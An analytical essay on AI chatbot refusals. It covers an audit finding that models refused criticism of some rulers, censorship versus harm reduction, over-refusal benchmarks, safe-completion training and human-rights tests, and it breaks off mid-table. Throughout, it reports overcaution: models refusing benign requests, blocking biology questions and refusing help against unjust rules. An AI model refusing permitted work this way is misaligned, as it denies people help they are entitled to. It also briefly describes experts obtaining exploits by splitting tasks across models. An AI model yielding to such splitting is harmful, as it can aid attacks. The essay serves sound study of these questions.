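Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the Board asked. It refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. In one refusal to write about Turkey's president, it said it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", which its other answers contradict. When asked for a flyer against the Thai king, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy.

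The Board rightly treats such explanations as unreliable, even though they may look like confessions. A model generates a reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what produced the refusal. The Board saw only the models' answers, and a pattern in those could come from the training text, post-training, a deliberate restriction or a mixture. The Board suspects that the weaker differences come from associations in the training text and the more consistent ones from alignment, but it did not test this.

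### Why the models may have refused

One possible cause of these refusals is a general caution about users' safety. People in Thailand go to prison for insulting the king, and a model that has learned to avoid endangering users might refuse to help them do it. The models' opinions support this. When they said there was no good reason to join a protest, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk if the government was restrictive, compared with 12% if it was permissive. Llama 4 Maverick's refusals are also hard to explain as sympathy for restrictive governments. It refused 30% of the requests to criticise them, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support one, it advised against it, nearly always citing human rights.

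The Board objects that the user was in Australia, where such criticism is legal, so the refusals extended foreign restrictions to a free country. But the models probably had no information about the user's location. The request for a flyer began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and a reader would naturally assume that the user planned to attend. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits a concern about safety. The Board could test this by repeating the requests with an added sentence saying that the protest was in Brisbane. If the refusals stopped, that would suggest they were a clumsy safety precaution, an explanation that would be much weaker if they continued.

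Taiwan fits neither account well. It protects free speech, so criticising its president carries no comparable legal risk, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. A plausible but untested explanation is that the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject because of its dispute with China.

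DeepSeek's answers about China are easier to interpret. Both of its models always said that people should not protest against the Chinese authorities, and DeepSeek-V3 sided with those authorities in every answer to the opinion questions. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its answers to these questions, but sided with the Turkish government in only 2%. One would expect this pattern from a developer subject to Chinese law, though the audit can't show that the law caused it.

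### Whether there can be censorship without a censor

If nobody at Anthropic or Google wanted to protect the king of Thailand, and the refusals were an accident of safety training, they would not be censorship under Pan and Xu's definition, because neither company acted under a government order. Wang and Göksel's definition would also exclude them, because it requires suppression to be intentional. Yet near the end of their essay, Wang and Göksel ask how common "unintended censorship" is, which is a contradiction under their own definition.

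The Board writes that the spread of such restrictions could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it. The phrase is apt if a government's restrictions did shape the model, because then there is a censor, even if it never had the model in mind. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Censors delete some texts and alter others, writers learn to avoid certain subjects, and a model then learns from what is left. The researchers trained a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, then used it to examine the answers of popular models. They found signs of censorship bias in every model they tested.

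Propaganda can have a similar effect. According to Fortune (2026), a version of Llama 2 described China as democratic after Waight and colleagues trained it on 64,000 items of state-scripted news. But ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the same researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

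In such cases it seems more accurate to say that the model passes on the effects of censorship than that its developer censors. The Australian who wanted a flyer would see the same refusal whatever its cause, but the cause affects who is to blame and how to fix it. A developer that obeys a censor needs a reason to stop, such as public pressure or a law, while one whose model learned from censored text needs better training text and better tests. If the refusals come only from excessive caution about users' safety, there may be no censor, and "over-refusal" describes them better.

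Once the Board has shown a company that its model mocks King Charles but not the king of Thailand, leaving the model that way becomes a choice, even if the difference began by accident. If the company keeps the difference because it sees a benefit, such as being able to sell its products in Thailand, the suppression has become intentional and Wang and Göksel's definition applies. If it keeps the difference because Thai officials demanded it, Pan and Xu's definition applies too.

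Outsiders could tell these cases apart more easily if companies disclosed more. The Board wants them to publish the government demands they receive, as some social media companies already do, and to tell users when a law or an official request has affected an answer. Such a notice would have to come from the company's records, because the model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable.

Developers can also reduce the disparity without knowing its cause, and without making a model lax about violence. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to criticise anyone, but they were also the most willing to write about violence against leaders, refusing only 72% and 73% of those requests. GPT-5.2 refused more than 97% of the requests about violence and treated the two groups of governments almost alike, though it did so by refusing nearly a quarter of the requests to criticise either group.

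## The harm-reduction defence of trained refusals

Developers usually defend trained refusals by pointing to the injuries they prevent. They argue that some answers make it more likely that somebody will be seriously hurt, that training makes a model less likely to give those answers, and that other users lose little by the restriction, or would if developers designed it well. They conclude that the restriction is justified. A refusal could meet all these conditions and still be censorship in Wang and Göksel's broad sense, since they accept that some censorship is unobjectionable.

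At best, the harm-reduction argument justifies particular refusals. Requests for a bomb recipe, a drug dose and a campaign slogan differ in how serious the possible harm is, how much a refusal reduces the risk, and how many harmless users it turns away, so justifying one refusal does not justify the others.

### Mill's principle and the needle exchange

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. Their own good is not a sufficient reason. In his best-known example about speech, a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish someone who voices it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In front of the mob, the same opinion leads much more directly to violence.

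A model that explains why terrorists have used a certain explosive resembles the newspaper in Mill's example. One that supplies quantities and wiring to a user who has named a target is closer to his speaker in front of the mob, and Mill's principle supports withholding that answer. It does not support refusals that protect competent adults from themselves or readers from offence. Mill was also writing about coercion by law and public opinion, and a developer whose model declines to help has not coerced anyone. His principle is therefore stricter than a developer needs, though it becomes more relevant as people come to depend on a few models.

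In public health, harm reduction has a narrower meaning. A needle exchange gives clean needles to people who inject drugs, to prevent HIV and other infections, and does not require them to stop. Some people will inject drugs even where it is illegal, and turning them away makes it more dangerous. The same reasoning often counts against refusals by chatbots. Someone who is going to take two drugs tonight is better off knowing whether the combination can kill.

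The two ideas can conflict in a single answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a test in which the model declined to name a dose for injection and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Needle-exchange staff give advice like this as part of their job. Anthropic's grading flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. In July, Anthropic had similarly found Claude Opus 5's answers longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

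Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and it has reason to be cautious, since a chatbot, unlike a nurse, cannot see who is asking. But a model can evidently get a lower harmlessness score for doing what a public-health worker would do. Developers who call their refusals harm reduction mostly use the term in Mill's sense, to mean preventing harm to others.

### Which answers raise the risk

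The evidence is clearest where the output harms people directly, without anyone having to act on it. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to make them appear almost naked, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and xAI restricted the feature. The episode shows how much damage a popular system can do when its restrictions are weak, but not whether the right remedy was better training or a better filter.

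Instructions are different because somebody has to carry them out. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It based these judgments on tests of the model's capabilities, not on any attack, and holds them with some uncertainty. Still, waiting for a recorded case would be a poor policy for a rare catastrophe.

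Conversations about suicide are harder to assess. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Her story does not show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to her death, and a flat refusal might have ended the only conversation in which she was open. In such cases the danger may lie in what an answer leaves out, such as a push towards human help, which refusing would not supply.

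### Whether training lowers the risk

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model before and after refusal training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 40,000 example refusals of requests for political manipulation. The model's rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics.

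The same training raised the model's refusal rate on safe requests from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. A model can avoid unsafe answers by refusing nearly everything, but it would be almost useless, so a fall in unsafe answers means little without the refusal rate on safe requests. The model was also trained to imitate example refusals rather than through preference training, so the result is evidence about post-training in general.

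Most of the figures for finished products come from developers. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of its answers gave no harmful help, a slightly lower share than for other recent Claude models. On single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm, the figure was 99.3%.

Long conversations were much harder. When a simulated user discussed suicide or self-harm over many turns, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, the figure rose to 94%. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and seven percentage points respectively, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of the protection therefore came from instructions that Anthropic added after training. Another business building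 on the model may get weaker protection unless it writes comparable instructions.

Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. In September, OpenAI reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the danger is typically not clear from any one message.

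Transluce, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found improvement. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes handled fiction and roleplay about suicide poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The comparison across two years of releases is good evidence that products have become safer, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effects of other changes.

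*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports less encouraging research from October, which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A count of harmful answers can miss this kind of omission.

All these tests grade answers rather than count injuries. It is reasonable to infer that fewer bomb recipes mean a lower risk of bombings, even if nobody can measure the effect. It is harder to infer that better-graded conversations mean fewer suicides, because that depends on whether the graders know which responses help. For example, Anthropic's experts marked Fable 5.1 down for tending to acknowledge that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions. They may well be right, but a person in distress might stop listening to a chatbot that denies it.

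### What harmless users lose

A developer could justify almost any refusal if harmless users lost nothing by it. Researchers usually measure this loss by the rate of over-refusal, which depends heavily on who writes the test questions.

| Test | Models | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own questions on sensitive subjects | Claude Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 0% |
| The same questions | Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 0.34% |
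| XSTest | Six models from three developers | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that look dangerous | The same six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Benign biology prompts from *RefusalBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| The same prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

The XSTest and FalseReject results come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. XSTest was once demanding, but nearly all current models pass it, so a low score is no longer very informative. Developers may have intended some of the refusals on FalseReject, since the people who labelled its requests as safe were not applying each developer's rules. Even so, a range of 15% to 45% is hard to reconcile with the claim that over-refusal is solved.

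The biology figures, from *RefusalBench* (2026), rest on only 12 benign prompts, each asked five times, and concern models that Anthropic has since replaced. On the full set of 36 prompts, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing. But reframing the requests in one way raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%, so a single refusal rate can describe a model poorly.

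The rarer dangerous requests are, the more harmless users a model turns away for each dangerous one. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject is dangerous, and that a model refuses it along with 0.34% of the others. The model then turns away three or four harmless users for every dangerous one. If it refuses 30% of the others, it turns away about 300. Refusing that many harmless users might be justified to prevent a biological attack, but not to keep someone from learning to pick a lock.

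Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, passing them to a less capable model. The company said that misuse could be catastrophic and that perfecting the safeguards first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for its classifiers, and the number of biology questions diverted in its tests fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results and symptoms now reach Fable 5, but those on virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

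The effect reached well beyond people asking about pathogens. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks because it flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Filters outside the model made these decisions, so the refusals are evidence about the harm-reduction defence but not about preference training. The same argument from harm is used to justify both kinds of refusal, and a student with a biology question loses the same answer either way.

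Greater safety in a model sometimes still comes with more over-refusal. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Other results suggest that this trade-off can be avoided. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

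How much a user loses from a refusal also depends on what they can still get. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then consistently answered 263 of them. In these cases the models withheld usable material, but people who wanted to understand the subject could still get an explanation if they thought to ask for one.

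### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

OpenAI has tried to reduce the loss by changing what its training rewards. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material at a distance. Refusals of this kind stop candid users but not those who word their requests carefully.

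Under the newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completion, the model learns to judge its own answer. It first imitates examples of three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer as

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Some invented scores show what this encourages:

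| Answer to a request for dangerous details | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Useful answer with a slight breach of policy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal earns almost no reward, so the model learns to give whatever help the policy allows. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful while strictly obeying the policy. But because the formula multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, a very useful answer that breaks the policy slightly can score higher than a fully compliant but less useful one. How strictly this enforces the policy depends on how much small breaches lower the safety score.

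OpenAI also changed its policy's test for illicit behaviour from whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model may therefore outline car thieves' common methods but may not give a working procedure. If users say that they intend to hurt someone, it should refuse even the outline.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. It was also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. It scored slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit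 behaviour, which the researchers attribute to less serious failures.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scale, which by definition scores a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. The judgements of human reviewers are more convincing. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

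The newer models' unsafe answers seem to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not account for the whole difference.

In OpenAI's example, GPT-5 tells the user which details it is leaving out and why. But safe completions can also be general answers that do not mention what is missing, and some users will assume the model has no more information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an approach that refuses explicitly and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is less flexible than safe completions, but users can see that the model has refused.

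### Refusing part of a topic

Developers can also narrow which questions within a topic a model refuses, rather than limit the detail in its answers as safe completions do. López-Ávila and colleagues at Multiverse Computing wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. The 74% refusal rate on XSTest suggests that their ordinary refusal training had failed badly at this kind of distinction.

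Their remedy was to train on pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in purpose. For example, one request might ask for messages to frighten a group of voters away from the polls, and the other might ask how officials choose polling places. The model learns to refuse the harmful request and to answer the benign one much as it did before.

They tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs, using a version of the model that started with a less extreme problem. Adding the benign halves of such pairs to its training cut refusals of benign requests from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%. In a separate comparison, replacing benign answers borrowed from another source with the model's own checked answers cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15% to 5%.

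This is good evidence that broad refusals often result from careless training data and are not necessary for safety, though it comes mainly from one small model and one topic. Commercial models already make similar distinctions, but less reliably. In a test of influence campaigns, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 helped with legitimate messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent voices.

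A precise boundary is not necessarily a good one, since the same technique could teach a model to refuse only criticism of a president. López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between manipulation and legitimate information a "normative deployment choice", and say that whoever draws it should be transparent and accountable. The method can reduce what users lose, but someone still has to show that the refused requests are dangerous.

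### Protecting adults from themselves

Mill's principle does not easily justify refusals about suicide, drugs and extreme diets, because the person at risk is the one asking. A critic can reasonably argue that competent adults are entitled to information about their own bodies, and that a company should not decide what is good for them.

Mill himself allowed an exception. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, an official may hold them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, a warning is enough, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think clearly. This exception covers many people who talk to a chatbot in a suicidal crisis, but not a healthy adult who calmly asks about the risks of a long fast.

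In practice, a model often cannot tell these people apart. Anthropic tests for this with three kinds of requests: clear signs of danger, benign questions such as those about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous cases such as fiction. In the claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to avoid precise diet and nutrition figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder. A rule triggered by signs of danger is easier to defend than one that withholds the figures from everyone. OpenAI's stricter limits for users under 18 are also much less objectionable than treating all adults like teenagers, if the system estimates users' ages correctly.

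Safe completions are still paternalistic. OpenAI's helpfulness score rewards answers that serve the user's "underlying well-being and goals", and OpenAI decides what well-being means. A mountaineer who asks how to climb alone without a rope may get a well-meant suggestion to hire a guide. For risks that fall only on a competent adult, the public-health approach of giving the warning and the safer method, then letting the person decide, seems better.

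### Information available elsewhere

The objection that refusing is pointless when the user can find the same answer in a library is strong for isolated facts. It is weaker for help with a whole task, because a model can combine scattered sources, adapt them to the user's equipment and find out why an attempt failed. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", the objection fails for the most dangerous requests.

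In other cases, developers accept the objection. Anthropic found that when a user claimed an academic or protective purpose, Fable 5.1 sometimes gave specific details of how abusers groom children. It concluded that the details would not meaningfully help an abuser, because literature written to protect children contains the same level of detail. The same reasoning seems to apply to lock picking.

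Opus 4.7's refusals in *RefusalBench* can have prevented little if users could get equally good answers from models that refused almost nothing. The refusals matter more if those other models are less capable. A determined user can also split a task between models. In tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, outside experts obtained working exploits in four sessions by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked innocent and a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results alone. If so, Fable 5.1's help added little danger, and refusing it would have done little to improve safety.

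### Stretching the word "harm"

Everyone opposes harm, so people who want to restrict something else can justify it by calling it harmful. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could widen the legal meaning of "harmful content" on the pretext of national security and use it against dissent or minorities. China's rules for chatbots show how easily this can happen.

The stretching can be much milder. OpenAI's tests of safe completions covered erotic content and hate speech as well as weapons and private data, and OpenAI counted an answer as unsafe if it broke the policy for its category. A consensual erotic story for an adult may break such a policy without injuring anyone. A company may have decent reasons, including taste and reputation, not to let its model write one, but a rise in the model's safety score would then partly measure obedience to the company's rules.

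Defenders can reply that misuse of the word "harm" does not refute the harm-reduction argument. If harm means serious injury to identifiable people, offence and dissent do not qualify, and a developer that refuses to discuss them needs another justification. Hate speech is a harder case, because abuse can drive people out of public life or encourage violence even when no single insult does. Here the defence needs evidence that the particular kind of content causes injury, not just a claim that the subject is sensitive.

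### Whom the refusal protects

Refusals also help a developer avoid lawsuits and bad headlines, possibly by turning away people who would have come to no harm. Companies have good reason to cite safety when their concern is liability, so critics are right not to take the stated motive on trust.

A selfish motive does not make a refusal unjustified, because a company that withholds bomb recipes only to avoid being sued is still withholding them. Liability law works by making injuries expensive for those who could prevent them. But while people can sue over answers that hurt them, they rarely sue over refusals, so a company that thinks only about lawsuits will refuse too much.

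Competition, by contrast, discourages refusals, because customers leave a product that keeps refusing them. Anthropic had both a commercial and a public-spirited reason to divert fewer biology questions. That pressure can lead to harm when a company gives too little thought to the people who are hurt, as with Grok's pictures of digitally undressed people. Competition also protects some users more than others, because a developer has much more reason to fix refusals that annoy hospitals and drug companies than those that affect people who want to inject drugs more safely.

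## Tests for telling harm reduction from censorship

Lawyers, researchers and auditors use several criteria to judge whether a refusal is harm reduction or censorship. These criteria depend less on motives, because a developer's stated motive doesn't settle the question. Each works well for some refusals but leads to implausible conclusions about others.

### The human-rights test

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets out when a government may restrict freedom of expression. The restriction must have a basis in law and serve a legitimate aim, which the article lists as protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary for that aim, which lawyers take to include being proportionate.

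The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets these words in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A law must be public and precise, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. The government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. It may never use the article to silence people who advocate multi-party democracy or human rights.

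These demands matter because almost any censor can name a worthy aim. China's rules for chatbots appeal to national unity and social stability, which sound much like national security and public order. A censor would find it far harder to show how an accurate account of a massacre would directly endanger anyone.

The requirement of a legal basis is poorly suited to trained refusals. A developer that decides by itself to withhold recipes for nerve agents fails a literal reading of this requirement because no law requires the refusal. A Chinese developer that withholds criticism of the Party can cite a law, though a ban on harming the nation's image might be too vague to meet the requirement. A sensible adaptation is to require a published rule clear enough for users to predict what the model will refuse.

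Developers have often fallen short of even that. In 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that chatbot companies' hate-speech policies did not properly specify which groups they protected or why. *That Violates My Policies*, a 2025 report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined eight developers and found their rules on hate speech and disinformation still generally vague. None of the eight disclosed its training data or its reinforcement learning process. Preference training makes clear rules harder to provide, because a refusal depends partly on a reward model's score, which nobody can look up in advance as they could a rule.

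A cruder legality test, which treats a rule's existence as reason enough to refuse, produces bad results. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that the user had a good reason to break. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the dataset's 1,290 cases, which involve authorities from national governments to landlords. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where something else in the request, such as forgery, would justify refusal.

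The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In one case, a journalist asked two models for help evading authoritarian censorship, and one refused. The models discussed why the rule did not deserve obedience in 57.5% of cases, so they often recognised the problem and still refused. Another model judged the answers, and many of the cases concern employers and housing associations, so these figures do not estimate how often models refuse to help people evade censorship. They do show that a model trained to respect rules can end up enforcing bad ones.

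Some uncontroversial refusals fail the necessity requirement. A school's mathematics chatbot, for example, might decline to discuss elections, which protects neither public order nor anyone's rights. Few people would call this censorship, because pupils can ask someone else. Article 19(3) is a test for governments, which can punish people and reach everyone in a country. The more a company's users depend on its model, the better the test suits that company.

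### How far the test binds companies

The Covenant binds only states. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company should avoid infringing human rights, including those in the Covenant, wherever it operates and even where local law doesn't require it. But the commentary distinguishes this responsibility from legal liability, which national law largely determines. Someone whose chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer can cite the Principles in a complaint but can't sue under them.

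A government could make the standard binding. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, states must protect people from private acts that impair their freedom of expression, as far as the right can apply between private parties. But a law that made developers produce particular answers might infringe the developers' freedom of expression, so a law requiring them to publish their rules and explain refusals would be easier to defend.

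Under the Principles, companies should both comply with applicable laws and respect human rights. Where the two conflict, they should honour human rights as far as the circumstances allow, and be able to show that they did. For example, Thai law might leave a developer little choice but to refuse to insult the king for a user in Bangkok, but it gives no reason to refuse a user in Brisbane. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies already handle such conflicts by blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

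The human-rights test also covers accidental refusals. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor writes as a member of the Board that many of the refusals it found could result from inadequate checking rather than deliberate censorship. Under the Principles, a company should look for such effects and correct them whether or not it intended them. Wang and Göksel's definition of censorship requires intention, so an accidental refusal can fail the human-rights test without counting as censorship under their definition.

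### Misuse by the powerful

Ball and Hackemann propose a criterion for identifying clear abuse. They count alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. They set aside disputes on which societies differ, such as where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

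The human rights test needs a standard such as Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to judge whether a limit is justified, because any refusal to give information limits access to it. Critics still have to show that the limit is unjustified.

The part about private interests is more distinctive, because it covers cases with no government involvement, such as an owner who trains a chatbot to hide his companies' accidents. Taken literally, though, it is too broad. A company that keeps its model from writing erotica to protect its brand is serving its own interests, and its users may have no way to appeal, but this is far less serious than hiding accidents. "At the expense of users" therefore has to mean a serious loss. The same part also misses popular abuses. If a developer suppressed a minority's religious views because most customers disliked them, only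 the appeal to human rights would rule this out.

### Viewpoint or risk

Restricting an answer looks like harm reduction if the developer does it because of what the answer would let someone do, such as make a poison, and like censorship if the developer does it because of what the answer would lead someone to think. The rule against political manipulation that López-Ávila and colleagues taught their model restricts answers for their risk rather than their viewpoint, provided that it applies to every party.

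The Future of Free Speech found that most of the commercial models it tested were more willing to write abstract arguments about contentious issues than social media posts about them. Its report suggests that developers may be warier of text that someone could immediately put before the public. If so, the restriction depends partly on how widely the text could spread, though it still keeps lawful opinions out of posts.

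Sometimes expressing a viewpoint creates the risk of harm. A speech that urges an angry crowd to burn down a mosque expresses an opinion about Muslims and may also get people killed. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit this kind of incitement, so a strict rule against restricting viewpoints would conflict with the same treaty that protects free expression.

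A rule that mentions only risk can also disadvantage one political side almost exclusively. Suppose a developer classifies all advice on getting around internet filters as a cybersecurity danger. The rule would apply equally to a dissident and a government minister, but only the dissident would need the advice. An auditor therefore has to examine who loses from a rule as well as its wording.

### Swapping the names

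A symmetry test is a more practical way to detect restriction by viewpoint. An auditor writes a request, changes only the person, party or country in it, and compares the model's answers. If the model mocks one president but refuses to mock another, the developer needs to explain the difference.

Yadav and colleagues give an example in which Qwen 2.5 refused a question set in China and answered its French counterpart. In its audit, the Oversight Board asked about offices, such as "the King", as well as named people, to reduce the effect of more famous leaders being better covered in the training text.

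Repetition matters because a model's answers vary. Suppose an auditor asks five times for a flyer against each of two leaders, and the model refuses twice in all. If refusals fall at random, both will concern the same leader 44% of the time, so that pattern is little evidence of bias. If the model refuses five times in all, the chance that every refusal concerns the same leader is only 0.8%. Across its audit, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing to criticise an authority were nearly nine times as high for restrictive governments, with a margin of error from about three to 27 times.

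A swap test is fair only if both versions of the request carry the same risk. SpeechMap, an index of how often models answer contentious requests, asked models to argue for outlawing various religions. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports compliance rates of 10.5% for Judaism, 18.5% for Islam, 27.4% for Christianity and 37.1% for Buddhism. A critic can call this favouritism, and a defender can reply that campaigns against Jews led to genocide within living memory, so the requests are not equally dangerous. The rates show that models treat the religions differently, but people must still judge whether the difference is justified.

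Historical questions are harder to swap because France has no exact counterpart to the Tiananmen killings. An auditor would have to choose a comparable event, and people might disagree with the choice.

A model can also pass by refusing equally often for every target, as GPT-5.2 nearly did in the Board's audit, but so would a government that banned all political discussion. A model may also pass on one kind of request and fail on another. Grok 4 Fast criticised every government it was asked to, yet it refused 89% of requests about violence against restrictive governments and only 61% of those about violence against permissive ones.

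### Notice and a way to contest

People who know that a model is withholding something can look elsewhere or object. The UN Human Rights Committee expects public bodies that refuse to release information to give reasons and allow an appeal. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to issue notices naming the country whose law or government affected an answer. In 2024, Meta adopted the Board's similar advice for its social networks and began telling users when it had removed their content at a government's request.

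It is easy to get models to explain their refusals better. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested models with requests that would breach the laws of war, and adding a standard safety instruction to the system prompt significantly improved most models' explanations for refusing. But even a fluent explanation is not proper notice if the model invented the reason.

Notifying users is especially important when the model doesn't visibly refuse. According to The Future of Free Speech, outright refusals have become rare on lawful but controversial topics, but there is modest evidence that models sometimes give arguments contrary to those requested. A user who asked for the case against a policy would notice if the model argued for it instead, but might not notice if the model gave a weak version of the case against it.

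The United Nations recommends that companies run their own accessible, predictable and fair complaints procedures, which would give users a way to contest refusals. An appeal about a single answer will usually come too late to help a user who needed the flyer right away. But if hundreds of people report refusals about the same king, the developer can find the pattern and change the training examples.

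A bad restriction is still bad even if users are told about it and can appeal it. A chatbot that announced "Chinese law forbids me to discuss 1989" would be more honest than one that changed the subject, but it would still be censoring. Some justified refusals also can't be fully explained, because telling a would-be poisoner exactly which step their plan is missing would help them complete it.

### Availability elsewhere

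When information is easy to find elsewhere, the case for refusing to provide it is weaker, but a refusal also does the user little harm. When information is hard to find, a refusal may prevent more harm or deprive people of more knowledge, depending on what the information is. A recipe for a nerve agent and a suppressed account of a massacre may both be hard to find, but a model should refuse to provide only the recipe.

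The availability of information elsewhere therefore shows how much a refusal matters, but not whether to refuse. Availability also varies between users. A lawyer in London with a library card has alternatives that a teenager in Chengdu with one permitted chatbot does not.

### Seven requests

The table applies the criteria to seven requests, assuming a developer has trained a general chatbot to refuse each one for everyone. The notice column lists what a user should learn from the refusal.

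| Request | Article 19(3) | Misuse by the powerful | Viewpoint or risk | Symmetry | Notice | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to synthesise a nerve agent | Supports refusal | No | Risk | Passes | A general reason, without technical detail | In part |
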